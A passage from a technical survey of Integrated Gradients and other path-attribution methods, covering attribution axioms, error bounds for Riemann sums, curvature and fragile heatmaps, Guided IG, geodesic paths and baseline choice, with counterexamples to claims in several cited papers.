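On a coordinate-monotone path, features with the same value in the baseline and the input get zero attribution. If only one feature differs, it therefore gets the entire difference in output, which satisfies sensitivity (a). The same property gives black pixels zero attribution when the baseline is black.

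### Paths along which the output rises

Rising output depends on the model as well as the path. The output's rate of change is the sum of the feature traces $h_i(\alpha)$ from the previous section, so rising output requires that this sum is never negative. Where the output falls, at least one feature trace must be negative.

Suppose a classifier's confidence is 0.1 at the baseline, rises to 0.9 partway along the path, and ends at 0.6. The contributions on the way up sum to 0.8 and those on the way down sum to $-0.3$, for a total of 0.5. If one feature causes the rise and another causes the fall, their attributions are 0.8 and $-0.3$, so both changes are visible. If the same feature causes both, its attribution is 0.5, which doesn't show that the confidence fell.

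The cancellation can be total. Let $F = e^{-(x_1 + x_2 - 1)^2}$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. Along the straight path between them, the output rises from 0.37 to 1 at the midpoint and then falls back to 0.37. Each feature contributes about 0.32 on the way up and $-0.32$ on the way down, so both IG attributions are 0. Yet changing either feature alone from 0 to 1 would raise the output from 0.37 to 1.

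Completeness still holds here, as it did for the one-feature bump in the first section. It does not depend on confidence increasing along the path, although Choi and colleagues write in their conclusion that such an increase "preserves the completeness axiom". A fall in output can, however, make the total less useful. When confidence peaks partway along the path, the attributions still sum only to the difference between the endpoints, which may be much smaller than the changes in between.

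Their argument for expecting the output to rise is also weak. They reason that each point on the path should have at least as high a confidence as the points before it because it is closer to the input. But in the example above, the midpoint has a higher output than every later point, including the input. The rank correlations in the first section show that the output often falls along the IG path on trained image classifiers too.

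Neither a coordinate-monotone path nor a rising output implies the other. In the bell-shaped example, the output falls even though no feature reverses. On the three-segment path for $x_1(1 - x_2)$, the output never falls even though the second pixel reverses.

Rising output does not rule out negative attributions either. Along the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the output of $2x_1 - x_2$ rises steadily from 0 to 1, and IG returns $(2, -1)$. The negative attribution is sensible because the second feature lowers the output, although the first feature raises it by more.

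### Attributions that respond in the right direction

Non-decreasing positivity, the axiom that repaired the uniqueness theorem, has a much stronger condition than rising output along one path. It requires that the output not fall along any coordinate-monotone path. The model $2x_1 - x_2$ fails this condition because its output falls when $x_2$ moves first.

IG always satisfies the axiom. If no coordinate-monotone path lowers the output, then moving a single feature towards its input value cannot lower the output anywhere in the box between baseline and input. Hence $(x_i - x_i')\,\partial F/\partial x_i$ is never negative in the box, and neither is its integral along the straight path, which is the IG attribution.

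Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, proves a version that is more useful when the direction of the effect is known for only some features. If the model's output never decreases as feature $i$ increases, and no feature is below its baseline value, then IG's attribution to feature $i$ is zero or positive. The other features can affect the output in any way. Chen's main example is credit scoring, where an extra overdue payment should never lower the predicted probability of default.

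#### Comparing features by their derivatives

The previous section mentioned an axiom that compares the partial derivatives of two models. This is symmetric monotonicity. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state it in terms of credit per unit of change. If $\partial F/\partial x_i \le \partial G/\partial x_j$ everywhere in the box between baseline and input, then

$$\frac{A_i(x, x', F)}{x_i - x_i'} \;\le\; \frac{A_j(x, x', G)}{x_j - x_j'}.$$

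A feature with $x_i = x_i'$ must get zero attribution. IG satisfies the inequality because $\mathrm{IG}_i/(x_i - x_i')$ is the average of the partial derivative along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, and a partial derivative that is smaller everywhere has a smaller average.

When $F$ and $G$ are the same model, the axiom compares two of its features. Chen studies this case separately and calls it strong pairwise monotonicity. Suppose $x_1$ counts payments more than two months overdue, $x_2$ counts payments one to two months overdue, and the probability of default is $\min(0.2x_1 + 0.1x_2,\ 0.3)$. A longer delay is always at least as serious as a shorter one, so it should get at least as much credit per payment.

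For an applicant with six long delays and one short one, and a baseline with none, IG gives about 0.046 to each long delay and 0.023 to the short one, which keeps the model's two-to-one ratio. Shapley-Shubik gives the six long delays 0.25 between them, or about 0.042 each, and the short one 0.05, which makes the short delay look more serious than a long one. This happens because one of its two paths adds the short delay first, before the cap of 0.3 has any effect, while the long delays reach the cap on both paths.

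Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive the requirement of zero credit when $x_i = x_i'$ as a limit. If the partial derivative always lies between two constants $c$ and $d$, comparison with the linear models $cx_i$ and $dx_i$ shows that the feature's credit per unit also lies between $c$ and $d$. The credit must then shrink to zero as $x_i$ approaches $x_i'$. Any method that varies continuously with the input and satisfies completeness, the dummy axiom and this kind of monotonicity therefore gives no credit to a black pixel when the baseline is black, even if the method does not use the straight-line path.

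#### Raising one feature's value

Demand monotonicity compares attributions for two inputs to the same model. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) defines it as the requirement that, if the model is non-decreasing in a feature, raising that feature's value with everything else fixed should not reduce its attribution. In the original cost-sharing setting, this means that users cannot cut their own bill by demanding more.

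IG can badly violate this property. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, IG assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, as in the previous section. Raising $x_1$ to 5 increases the output to 3, but $x_2$ is now the smaller feature along the whole line, so IG assigns all of the output to $x_2$ and the attribution of $x_1$ drops from 1 to 0.

The failure does not depend on the kink. Chen works through an example from Friedman and Moulin's work on cost sharing, $F = x_1x_2/(x_1 + x_2)$ with $F = 0$ at the baseline $(0,0)$. Here

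$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \frac{x_1x_2^2}{(x_1+x_2)^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{IG}_1}{\partial x_1} = \frac{x_2^2(x_2 - x_1)}{(x_1+x_2)^3},$$

so the attribution of $x_1$ starts to fall as soon as $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$. With $x_2 = 1$, raising $x_1$ from 1 to 3 increases the output from 0.5 to 0.75 but reduces $x_1$'s attribution from 0.25 to about 0.19. The attribution of $x_2$, which has not changed, more than doubles.

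Changing one feature of the input changes the whole straight line, so IG evaluates the derivatives at different points. Shapley-Shubik avoids the problem because its paths move one feature at a time. Increasing $x_1$ lengthens the segment of each path on which $x_1$ moves, and if the model is non-decreasing in $x_1$, the added length cannot reduce the credit $x_1$ gets. In Chen's example, Shapley-Shubik gives $x_1$ half the output, and this credit rises from 0.25 to 0.375. IG has demand monotonicity on the models where the two methods always agree, which are additive functions plus products of different features.

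Demand monotonicity is also useful for catching mistakes. Sundararajan and Najmi report that Shapley-Shubik, which they call Baseline Shapley, gives 2.5 and $-1.5$ for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(5,1)$. These numbers cannot be right, because the second feature gets 0 when its value is 0, and by demand monotonicity its attribution cannot be negative when its value rises to 1. Their formula gives each feature 1/2.

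Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that demand monotonicity separates the two methods. They claim that Shapley-Shubik is the only method that satisfies it together with linearity, the dummy axiom, affine scale invariance and symmetry, and that IG is the only one if proportionality replaces demand monotonicity. This argument has the same kind of gap as the 2017 uniqueness claim, and Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result for IG in the same way. A result from the previous section also shows that the axioms conflict. Only IG satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and the version of symmetric monotonicity that covers ReLU networks, but IG fails demand monotonicity on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which a ReLU network can compute. No method can therefore satisfy all five axioms.

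How much this matters in practice is less clear. In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) also list demand monotonicity as a property that Shapley-Shubik has and IG lacks. They fitted ReLU networks to 10,000 samples from each of two simulated models and compared the two methods' attributions at 100 inputs. They judged the differences "not excessively big", but did not test how often raising a feature lowered its attribution.

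Chen doubts that demand monotonicity is always necessary, and suggests changing the baseline when it is. Suppose a borrower misses another payment and wants to know how that changed their score. With the borrower's previous record as the baseline, IG gives the extra missed payment zero or positive credit, provided no other feature has decreased. This works because the borrower is asking about a change from the previous record, not from a record with no missed payments.

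### Akhtar and Jalwana's sign condition

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards Credible Visual Model Interpretation with Path Attribution*, observe that path methods can give counter-intuitive results on image networks even though they satisfy the axioms, and argue that such networks may not fit the game-theoretic intuitions behind those axioms. In cost sharing, the cost is lowest when nobody demands anything and highest when all demands are met. According to Choi and colleagues, Akhtar and Jalwana prove that the corresponding assumption can fail for IG with a black baseline, because the model's highest or lowest confidence may lie partway along the path.

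Akhtar and Jalwana's remedy includes a criterion for valid path features, meaning the points that the path passes through. Choi and colleagues use a weak version of it that compares the signs of the gradient at the two ends of the path. Read feature by feature, it requires

$$\operatorname{sgn}\!\left(\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}\right)\cdot \operatorname{sgn}\!\left(\frac{\partial F(x')}{\partial x_i}\right) = 1.$$

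This excludes a feature whose increase would raise the score at one end of the path and lower it at the other. Choi and colleagues claim that rising output is enough to meet the condition.

It is not. Consider

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + (x_2 - 0.5)^2$$

with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. Along the straight line, the output is $\alpha + (\alpha - 0.5)^2 = \alpha^2 + 0.25$, which rises all the way from 0.25 to 1.25. But the partial derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $2(x_2 - 0.5)$, which is $-1$ at the baseline and $+1$ at the input. The product of the signs is $-1$, so the condition fails.

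IG gives $x_2$ an attribution of

$$\int_0^1 (2\alpha - 1)\,d\alpha = 0$$

and gives $x_1$ the entire change of 1. The second feature lowers the output by 0.25 in the first half of the path and raises it by 0.25 in the second half. The steady rise in $x_1$ hides both movements from anyone looking only at the total output. Halving $F$ keeps it between 0 and 1 on the whole square, like a probability, without affecting the argument.

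The claim fails because rising output restricts only a sum. At each point on the straight line, it requires

$$\sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \ge 0,$$

and one feature's positive term can make up for another's negative term. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features. The sign condition then imposes 150,528 separate requirements, while rising output imposes one at each point of the path.

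With a single feature, no other term can offset a negative one, so the claim is nearly true. It is also nearly true if the condition refers only to the output's derivative along the path, which is another way to read Choi and colleagues' notation. Even then, the derivative can be zero at one end of the path. The saturation example $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ has a derivative of 1 at the baseline and 0 at the input, so the product of the signs is 0 although the output never falls. Read literally, the condition excludes saturated inputs, which IG was designed to handle.

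The sign condition does not guarantee that the output rises either, because it applies only at the endpoints. The function $\sin(2\pi x)$ has the same positive derivative at 0 and at 1, but between them its output rises to 1, falls to $-1$ and returns to 0.

Requiring that the output never fall along any coordinate-monotone path, as in non-decreasing positivity, would prevent a feature from raising the output at one point and lowering it at another. The counterexample fails this stricter test because its output falls from 0.25 to 0 along a path that moves $x_2$ first. Few image classifiers are likely to pass, since no pixel could lower the output at any point in the box between baseline and input.

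Limiting curvature is a weaker way to keep signs stable. In the counterexample, the derivative with respect to $x_2$ changes by 2 along the path because the second derivative is 2 and $x_2$ changes by 1. If the second derivative were below 1, a derivative that started at $-1$ could not reach zero by the end of the path.

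## Curvature, numerical error and fragile attributions

Besides keeping signs stable, low curvature makes the path integral easier to compute and the attributions harder to manipulate. But papers on attribution use "curvature" for several quantities that can vary independently.

An attribution path can bend, although IG always uses a straight line, whatever the model. Zhang and colleagues measure how much a path bends by dividing its length by the straight-line distance between its ends. Their paths follow a generative model, but the average ratio on a set of small photographs is only 1.02.

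The gradient can also change along the path. On the straight line, its rate of change is

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\nabla F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = H\,(x - x'),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian at that point.

Finally, the level surface, which contains all the inputs with the same output, can bend. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so the surface's curvature measures how fast the gradient changes direction as the input moves along it.

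The curvature of a function's level surfaces does not determine how much its gradient changes along a path. The level surfaces of $F = (x_1 + x_2)^2$ are straight lines, but its gradient grows from $(0,0)$ to $(4,4)$ along the straight path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The gradient of $F = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ is constant along the straight path from $(0.1, 0.1)$ to $(1,1)$, even though its level surfaces are circles. Choi and colleagues' low-curvature condition concerns second derivatives, but they support it partly with a result about level surfaces. They also say that their straight paths have "low geodesic curvature".

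### The error of a sum with B steps

Let $d = x - x'$, and let $L$ be the largest factor by which the Hessian stretches any vector (its norm) at any point on the segment from $x'$ to $x$. Then feature $i$'s partial derivative at $x' + \alpha d$ changes at a rate of at most $L\lVert d\rVert$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1.

On each step, the sum replaces the derivative with its value at the end of the step. A distance $s$ before the end, the two differ by at most $L\lVert d\rVert s$. Integrating this over a step of length $1/B$ gives an error of at most $L\lVert d\rVert/(2B^2)$, and there are $B$ steps. Multiplying by $|d_i|$ gives

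$$\big|\text{error in } \mathrm{IG}_i\big| \;\le\; \frac{L\,|d_i|\,\lVert d\rVert}{2B} \;\le\; \frac{L\,\lVert d\rVert^2}{2B}.$$

The model $F = Lx^2/2$ reaches this bound with baseline 0 and input 1. IG is $L/2$ and the sum is $L/2 + L/(2B)$.

Doubling the number of steps halves the bound, and halving the distance to the baseline divides it by four. But a feature's attribution is $d_i$ times its average derivative, so it also shrinks with the distance, and the bound relative to the attribution falls only in proportion to the distance. $L$ is hard to compute for most networks, although the Hessian of a Gaussian mixture has a closed formula.

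The same bound applies to the completeness gap, because the second derivative of the output along the path is $d^\top H d$, which has absolute value at most $L\lVert d\rVert^2$. The gap can be zero even when individual attributions are wrong, because their errors can cancel. For $F = (x_1^2 - x_2^2)/2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the gap is zero for every $B$, but each attribution is off by $1/(2B)$. With one step, the Riemann sum gives attributions of $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1/2, -1/2)$.

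Choi and colleagues give a bound that looks the same, $M\lVert x - x'\rVert^2/(2B)$, but they define $M$ differently, as both the largest derivative of the gradient and the largest second derivative of the score with respect to $\alpha$. These are not equal, because the derivative of the gradient is $Hd$, which contains one factor of the distance, and the second derivative of the score is $d^\top H d$, which contains two. Their formula then multiplies by the squared distance again.

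This matters for short paths, such as those in their experiments, where the baseline is 0.25 from the image. For $F = Lx^2/2$ at that distance, their formula with the second derivative of the score underestimates the error by a factor of 16. It also fails for $(x_1^2 - x_2^2)/2$ at any distance, because the score is constant along the path and $M$ is zero. Replacing $M$ with $L$ corrects the formula. Their conclusion that lower curvature allows the same precision with fewer steps still holds.

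Choi and colleagues also compared heatmaps computed with 1, 15 and 30 steps, and reported that those from their own baselines stayed consistent. One likely reason is that these baselines are close to the input, so the gradient changes little between them.

### Where to put the steps

Sampling the middle of each step instead of its end is an easy improvement. It gives the exact answer for any quadratic model, and on smooth models the error shrinks with $B^2$ instead of $B$.

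The steps can also have different lengths. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate error bound for a one-dimensional integral of $g(\alpha)$ with steps of length $h_k$:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |g'(\alpha_k)|\,h_k^2 .$$

The method then chooses the sample points that minimize this kind of bound. With many steps, each step's length at the minimum is inversely proportional to the square root of $|g'|$, so the points cluster where the gradient changes fastest.

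It is uncertain how much adaptive sampling helps IG. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) introduces a variant of IG that emphasizes the part of the path where the output changes most. Evenly spaced steps put few samples there, and adaptive sampling reduces the resulting error. It had only a minor effect on ordinary IG.

Another option is to use more steps for difficult baselines. *XU-RS* (2026), which applies IG to a language model, uses 512 points for 123 references and 2,048 for the other five. This takes 73,216 gradient evaluations, compared with 262,144 if every reference used 2,048 points. Without a run using 2,048 points throughout, the loss in accuracy is unknown.

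### Kinks in ReLU networks

The derivation of the error bound assumes that the Hessian exists everywhere on the segment. The Hessian of a ReLU network's logits does not exist at the kinks and is zero everywhere else. Taking $L$ only from the points where the Hessian exists would therefore give an error bound of zero. This bound is wrong for the saturation example $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, whose second derivative is zero except at $x = 1$. With baseline 0, input 2 and an odd number of steps $B$, the error is $1/B$.

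A bound based on total variation still works. Let $V_i$ be the sum of all the rises and falls in feature $i$'s derivative along the path, including jumps. Within a step, the derivative can differ from its final value by at most the variation in that step. Adding up the steps gives

$$\big|\text{error in } \mathrm{IG}_i\big| \;\le\; \frac{|d_i|\,V_i}{B}.$$

In the saturation example, the distance is 2 and the derivative drops once from 1 to 0, so the bound is $2/B$. An even number of steps puts one sample on the kink. If the software sets the derivative there to 0, as is common for ReLU units, the error is exactly $2/B$.

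The error still shrinks in proportion to $1/B$, but a shorter path helps less than on a smooth model. Shortening the path can remove kinks from it, but any kink that remains contributes its whole jump, so the bound then falls with the distance rather than with its square. Second derivatives also measure curvature poorly on such a network because they miss the kinks.

If the output itself jumps, as in Nguyen's mixture-of-experts model, neither bound applies.

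### Completeness gaps on a trained network

Zhang and colleagues measured the completeness gap for a ResNet-18 classifier on bird photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They used the gradient at the start of each step, along a path that follows a learned flow instead of IG's straight line. The standard errors they report imply a sample of just under 60 images.

| Steps | Average gap, relative to the output change | Steps × gap |
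|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.30% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 11.65% | 2.3 |
| 50 | 5.34% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.98% | 3.0 |
| 200 | 1.34% | 2.7 |

The last column would be constant if the gap were inversely proportional to the number of steps. It is nearly constant from 50 steps on, as we would expect from both bounds. Getting within 5% takes slightly more than 50 steps here, which is inside the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for IG.

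### Why curvature makes attributions fragile

More steps reduce numerical error, but the exact attributions can still change sharply between two nearly identical inputs. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can exploit such changes to produce almost any heatmap. In one example, a barely visible change to a photograph of a dog turned its heatmap into that of a cat.

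Their attack starts with an image $x$ and a target heatmap $h^t$ from another image. It searches for an altered image $\tilde{x}$ that minimizes

$$\lVert h(\tilde{x}) - h^t\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert g(\tilde{x}) - g(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the attribution method, $g$ is the network's output and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search uses a few thousand steps of gradient descent. To follow the first term downhill, it needs second derivatives of the network, which vanish for ReLU units. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU during the search with a smooth approximation called softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$, and tested the finished image on the original network.

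They attacked six attribution methods, including IG, on the VGG-16 network, using 100 images for each method. The altered heatmaps closely resembled the targets, every image kept its predicted class, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. They reported similar results for three other networks.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the attack's success by the curvature of the level surface, on which the output is constant. The altered image stays close to this surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it can change the gradient's direction a lot. Suppose the level surface is a circle with a radius of 0.01. Moving a quarter of the way round covers a distance of only 0.016, but the gradient turns from pointing entirely along $x_1$ to entirely along $x_2$.

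Their theorem makes this precise for softplus networks whose gradient is never close to zero. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient scaled to length 1. For two nearby points $p$ and $q$ on the same level surface,

$$\lVert n(p) - n(q)\rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_S(p, q) \;\le\; \beta C\, d_S(p,q),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface, $d_S$ is the distance along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. A large $\beta$ makes softplus more like ReLU and weakens the bound. At an actual ReLU kink the curvature is infinite. The distance along a folded surface can also be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two images that look alike may be far apart in the sense that matters here.

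The theorem gives only an upper limit. High curvature makes large changes possible but does not guarantee them.

As a defence, Dombrowski and colleagues computed the heatmap on a copy of the network with softplus units and a $\beta$ of about 1. This recovered the original heatmaps from manipulated images and made direct attacks on the smoothed method harder. However, the copy is a different function, so completeness holds for its output, not the original network's. Smoothing also breaks implementation invariance. The functions $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x/2)$ are identical, but with $\beta = 1$ their smoothed versions have derivatives of 0.73 and 0.62 at $x = 1$.

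### When IG changes smoothly with the input

The theorem above covers only the gradient at a single input. Lundstrom and colleagues ask whether IG attributions are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they change by at most a constant times the change in the input.

On smooth models they are. Suppose that $|\partial F/\partial x_i|$ never exceeds $M$, that the norm of the Hessian never exceeds $L$ anywhere in the input space, and that feature $i$ has a range of width $R_i$. Then the constant for feature $i$ is at most

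$$M + \frac{R_i L}{2}.$$

The first term comes from the factor $x_i - x_i'$ in the IG formula. The second comes from the path moving with the input. If the input moves by a distance $\delta$, the point at position $\alpha$ moves by $\alpha\delta$, so the derivative there changes by at most $\alpha L\delta$. The average of this bound over the path is $L\delta/2$.

The constant for the plain gradient is at most $L$, so if features range from 0 to 1, IG has the better guarantee when $M$ is below $L/2$, that is, on strongly curved models. The result assumes a fixed baseline. If a method computes a new baseline for each image, as Choi and colleagues do, the shift in the baseline adds to the change in the attribution.

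On ReLU networks, IG can fail to be Lipschitz continuous. Lundstrom and colleagues use the example $F = |x_1 - x_2|$ with baseline $(0,0)$. For any small $\varepsilon > 0$, the inputs $(1, 1-\varepsilon)$ and $(1, 1+\varepsilon)$ both have output $\varepsilon$. But IG gives $x_1$ an attribution of 1 for the first and $-1$ for the second, because the paths from the baseline to the two inputs run along opposite sides of the kink at $x_1 = x_2$. These values are exact integrals, so using more integration steps would not remove the difference.

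The jump occurs because the baseline lies on the kink. Moving the baseline to $(0.01, 0)$ makes the attributions continuous but not stable. As $x_2$ goes from 0.99 to 1.01, with $x_1$ fixed at 1, the attribution of $x_1$ falls from 0.99 to 0, although the output is 0.01 at both inputs.

### Guided IG

If steep regions cause the trouble, a path could try to avoid them. Kapishnikov and colleagues would ideally choose the path that minimizes

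$$\sum_i \int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\right| d\alpha ,$$

which counts every contribution as positive, so that opposite contributions cannot cancel. Finding that path would require knowing the model's output everywhere. Guided IG instead makes the cheapest-looking move at each step:

1. Compute the partial derivatives at the current point, starting from the baseline.
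2. Among the features that have not yet reached their input values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives.
3. Move only those features towards their input values, by an amount that depends on the total number of steps.
4. Add each feature's derivative times its movement to its attribution.
5. Repeat until every feature has reached its input value.

For $F = x_1(1 - x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the output is 0 at both points but rises to 0.25 midway along the straight line between them, and IG returns $(1/2, -1/2)$. At the baseline, the derivatives are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so Guided IG moves $x_2$ first. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is then 0, and both attributions are 0.

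Whether this is an improvement is debatable. At this input, turning $x_2$ off would raise the output from 0 to 1. IG's negative attribution reflects this effect, which Guided IG treats as noise.

The path can also be up to $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as the straight line for $n$ features, or 388 times for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. A long detour may pass through images unlike any in the training data. Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore suggest anchors, which are points on the straight line that the path must pass through. More anchors bring the result closer to IG, but an anchor may lie in a steep region. Each step also depends on the one before, so the steps for one image must run in sequence, whereas those of IG can run in parallel.

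### Geodesic paths

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, search for the whole path at once. They treat steep regions as expensive to cross and look for the cheapest route, which they call a geodesic. For models with few features, the method works as follows:

1. Sample points from the input space, and include the baseline and the input.
2. Connect each point to its nearest neighbours.
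3. Give each connection a cost equal to its length times the average size of the gradient along it.
4. Find the cheapest route from baseline to input with a standard shortest-path algorithm.
5. Integrate the partial derivatives along that route.

An image has too many features to cover with sampled points, so for images the method starts from the straight line and shifts its points, trading off distance from the line against the size of the gradient. The printed formula subtracts the gradient term, which would reward steep regions, but the description makes clear that the aim is to avoid them. Salek and Enguehard call this term "curvature", although it measures steepness. The method takes about 14 minutes per image, compared with about a second for IG.

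#### The half-moons test

Salek and Enguehard tested the method on two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, one for each class. They generated 10,000 points, with noise levels from 0.05 to 0.65, and trained a small ReLU network to tell the crescents apart. The network's output was nearly flat except at the boundary between the classes. With a baseline at $(-0.5, -0.5)$, IG gave very different attributions to points with nearly the same output. For some points, a large positive attribution for one feature cancelled a large negative one for the other.

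To score each method, they added up the absolute attributions for each point and took the half of the points with the largest totals. A method's purity is the share of these points that the network assigns to the upper crescent. Dividing the areas they report by the width of the noise range gives the average purity:

| Method | Average purity |
|---|---|
| Geodesic, with sampled points | 0.89 |
| Occlusion (removing features) | 0.87 |
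| Geodesic, with shifted points | 0.84 |
| IG | 0.81 |
| Guided IG | 0.60 |
| Random | 0.50 |

The test shows that the geodesic method reduces cancellation, but not that it divides credit correctly between the two features. A rule that always gave the entire change in output to the horizontal feature would rank the points by that change alone and do very well on the test.

#### The no-cancellation theorem

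Salek and Enguehard also propose a new axiom, No-Cancellation Completeness:

$$\sum_i |A_i| = |F(x) - F(x')|.$$

They state as a theorem that a path satisfies this axiom if and only if it is a geodesic. Both directions are false.

For the theorem, Salek and Enguehard define the length of a path as the integral of $|\nabla F \cdot \gamma'|$, the absolute rate of change of the output. This length is at least $|F(x) - F(x')|$, and it equals that value whenever the output never reverses direction. If the input has a higher output than the baseline, every path with rising output is therefore a geodesic. They acknowledge that geodesics are not unique in flat regions, but this definition gives zero length to all movement along a level surface, even where the model is steep. The algorithm with sampled points uses a different measure of length, which counts movement in every direction.

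The linear model $2x_1 - x_2$ from the previous section refutes one direction. Its output rises along the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so the line is a geodesic, but the attributions are $(2, -1)$. Their absolute values sum to 3, while the output changes by 1. A linear model has the same attributions on every path between these points, so choosing another path would not change the sum. The proof wrongly assumes that a geodesic always moves parallel to the gradient. Here, a path parallel to the gradient would leave $(0,0)$ in the direction $(2, -1)$ and never reach $(1,1)$.

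For the other direction, take $F(x) = x$ and a path that goes from 0 to 2 and back to 1. The only attribution is 1, which satisfies the axiom. However, the path has length 3, while the shortest path from 0 to 1 has length 1.

The axiom also conflicts with the older ones. Completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom already require the attributions for $2x_1 - x_2$ to be $(2, -1)$. Together with completeness, the new axiom would forbid negative attributions whenever the output rises overall, even for a feature that only lowers the output.

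A method can avoid cancellation by changing how it divides the output instead of changing the path. *IDGI* (2023) notes that only the part of each step along the gradient changes the output, and treats the rest as a source of noise separate from numerical error. It keeps only the part along the gradient, and so divides each change in output in proportion to the squared partial derivatives. For $2x_1 - x_2$ this gives $(0.8, 0.2)$, so nothing cancels, but $x_2$ gets positive credit even though it lowers the output.

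### What these paths lose in axioms

Neither Guided IG nor Salek and Enguehard's method keeps all of IG's axioms, although Salek and Enguehard write that theirs does. The table refers to the geodesic method with sampled points.

| Axiom | Guided IG | Geodesic method |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness, dummy, implementation invariance | Keeps | Keeps |
| Linearity | Loses | Loses |
| Affine scale invariance | Loses | Loses |
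| Sensitivity (a), non-decreasing positivity | Keeps | Can fail |
| Symmetry | Depends on how it breaks ties | Can fail |

The geodesic method loses linearity because, as in Guided IG, its path depends on the model. For $x_1x_2$ with baseline $(1,0)$ and input $(0,1)$, the gradient is smallest near the origin, so with enough sampled points the geodesic runs through $(0,0)$ and both attributions are 0. Adding $100x_1$ to the model makes the gradient almost constant and the path almost straight. Subtracting the attributions for $100x_1$ then leaves about $(-1/2, 1/2)$ for the product.

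Affine scale invariance fails because both methods compare partial derivatives, which depend on the features' units. For $F = x_1x_2 + 2x_1 + x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, Guided IG moves $x_2$ first and returns $(3, 1)$. Measuring $x_1$ in units a tenth as large divides its derivative by 10, so Guided IG moves $x_1$ first and returns $(2, 2)$. The failure matters little for pixels, which share a scale, but ages and incomes have no natural common unit.

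Guided IG keeps sensitivity (a) because its features never reverse. On a geodesic path they can, so the geodesic method can violate the axiom.

Whether Guided IG preserves symmetry depends on how it handles ties. For $x_1x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, both derivatives start at 0. If Guided IG moves tied features together, it returns $(1/2, 1/2)$. If it moves $x_1$ first, it returns $(0, 1)$. The geodesic method has a similar problem when a steep hill blocks the diagonal, because the routes around either side are equally long under its metric and the algorithm follows only one.

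Attributions from a curved path are still linear in the model if the path does not depend on the model. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between image and baseline into components. It adds the largest components first, so the image's broad structure appears before its fine detail. However, a pixel's brightness can still rise and then fall along this path. In a two-by-two image with three white pixels and one black one, and a black baseline, the black pixel rises to about 0.4 of full brightness before it returns to 0. The method can therefore give a pixel negative credit even if the model's output never falls as any pixel gets brighter, which cannot happen with IG and a black baseline.

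## Proximity to the input and to the data

Guided IG and the geodesic methods bend the path around steep regions. Choi and colleagues shorten it instead, by building a new baseline for each image:

1. Take one step of gradient ascent on the model's weights, so that the loss on this image rises and the model partly unlearns it.
2. Record the class probabilities that the altered model assigns to the image.
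3. Return to the original weights, and search in ten steps for a change to the image that makes the original model output those probabilities. After each step, rescale the change to a length of 0.25.
4. Run ordinary IG with the changed image as the baseline.

A length of 0.25 is very small for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1. It corresponds to a typical change of 0.0006 per value, about a sixth of one step on the usual 256-level scale. By comparison, the distance between a mid-grey image and a black one is 194.

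### What a baseline stands for

Most other baselines aim for an absence of information, which is hard to define. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model with blood sugar as a feature. A baseline of zero does not represent a missing measurement, because a blood sugar level of zero is fatal. Yet IG would give a patient with that level no credit for it. For images, the article compares several baselines:

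| Baseline | Drawback |
|---|---|
| One colour | Pixels of that colour get no credit |
| The most distant valid image | It still contains a lot of information about the original |
| A blurred copy | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get little credit |
| Uniform random noise | Some pixels match the input by chance and get no credit |
| The image plus Gaussian noise | Pixels can match by chance here too |

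Averaging over many random baselines helps, but it still requires choosing a distribution. Choi and colleagues found similar problems on corrupted photographs. IG with a blurred baseline failed on blurred photographs, and with a noisy baseline it gave erratic scores to neighbouring pixels of the same object.

### Weak dependence and completeness

As the previous section showed, a short path reduces the numerical error and may cross fewer kinks of a ReLU network. If the path crosses none, the baseline and the input lie in the same linear region, and a single step gives IG exactly.

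Choi and colleagues also base their case on a theorem. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, consider a piecewise-linear model

$$f(x) = w_k^\top x + b_k \quad \text{for } x \in U_k,$$

where the regions $U_k$ are open connected sets. A saliency map $S(x)$ assigns one number to each of the $D$ features. They define two properties:

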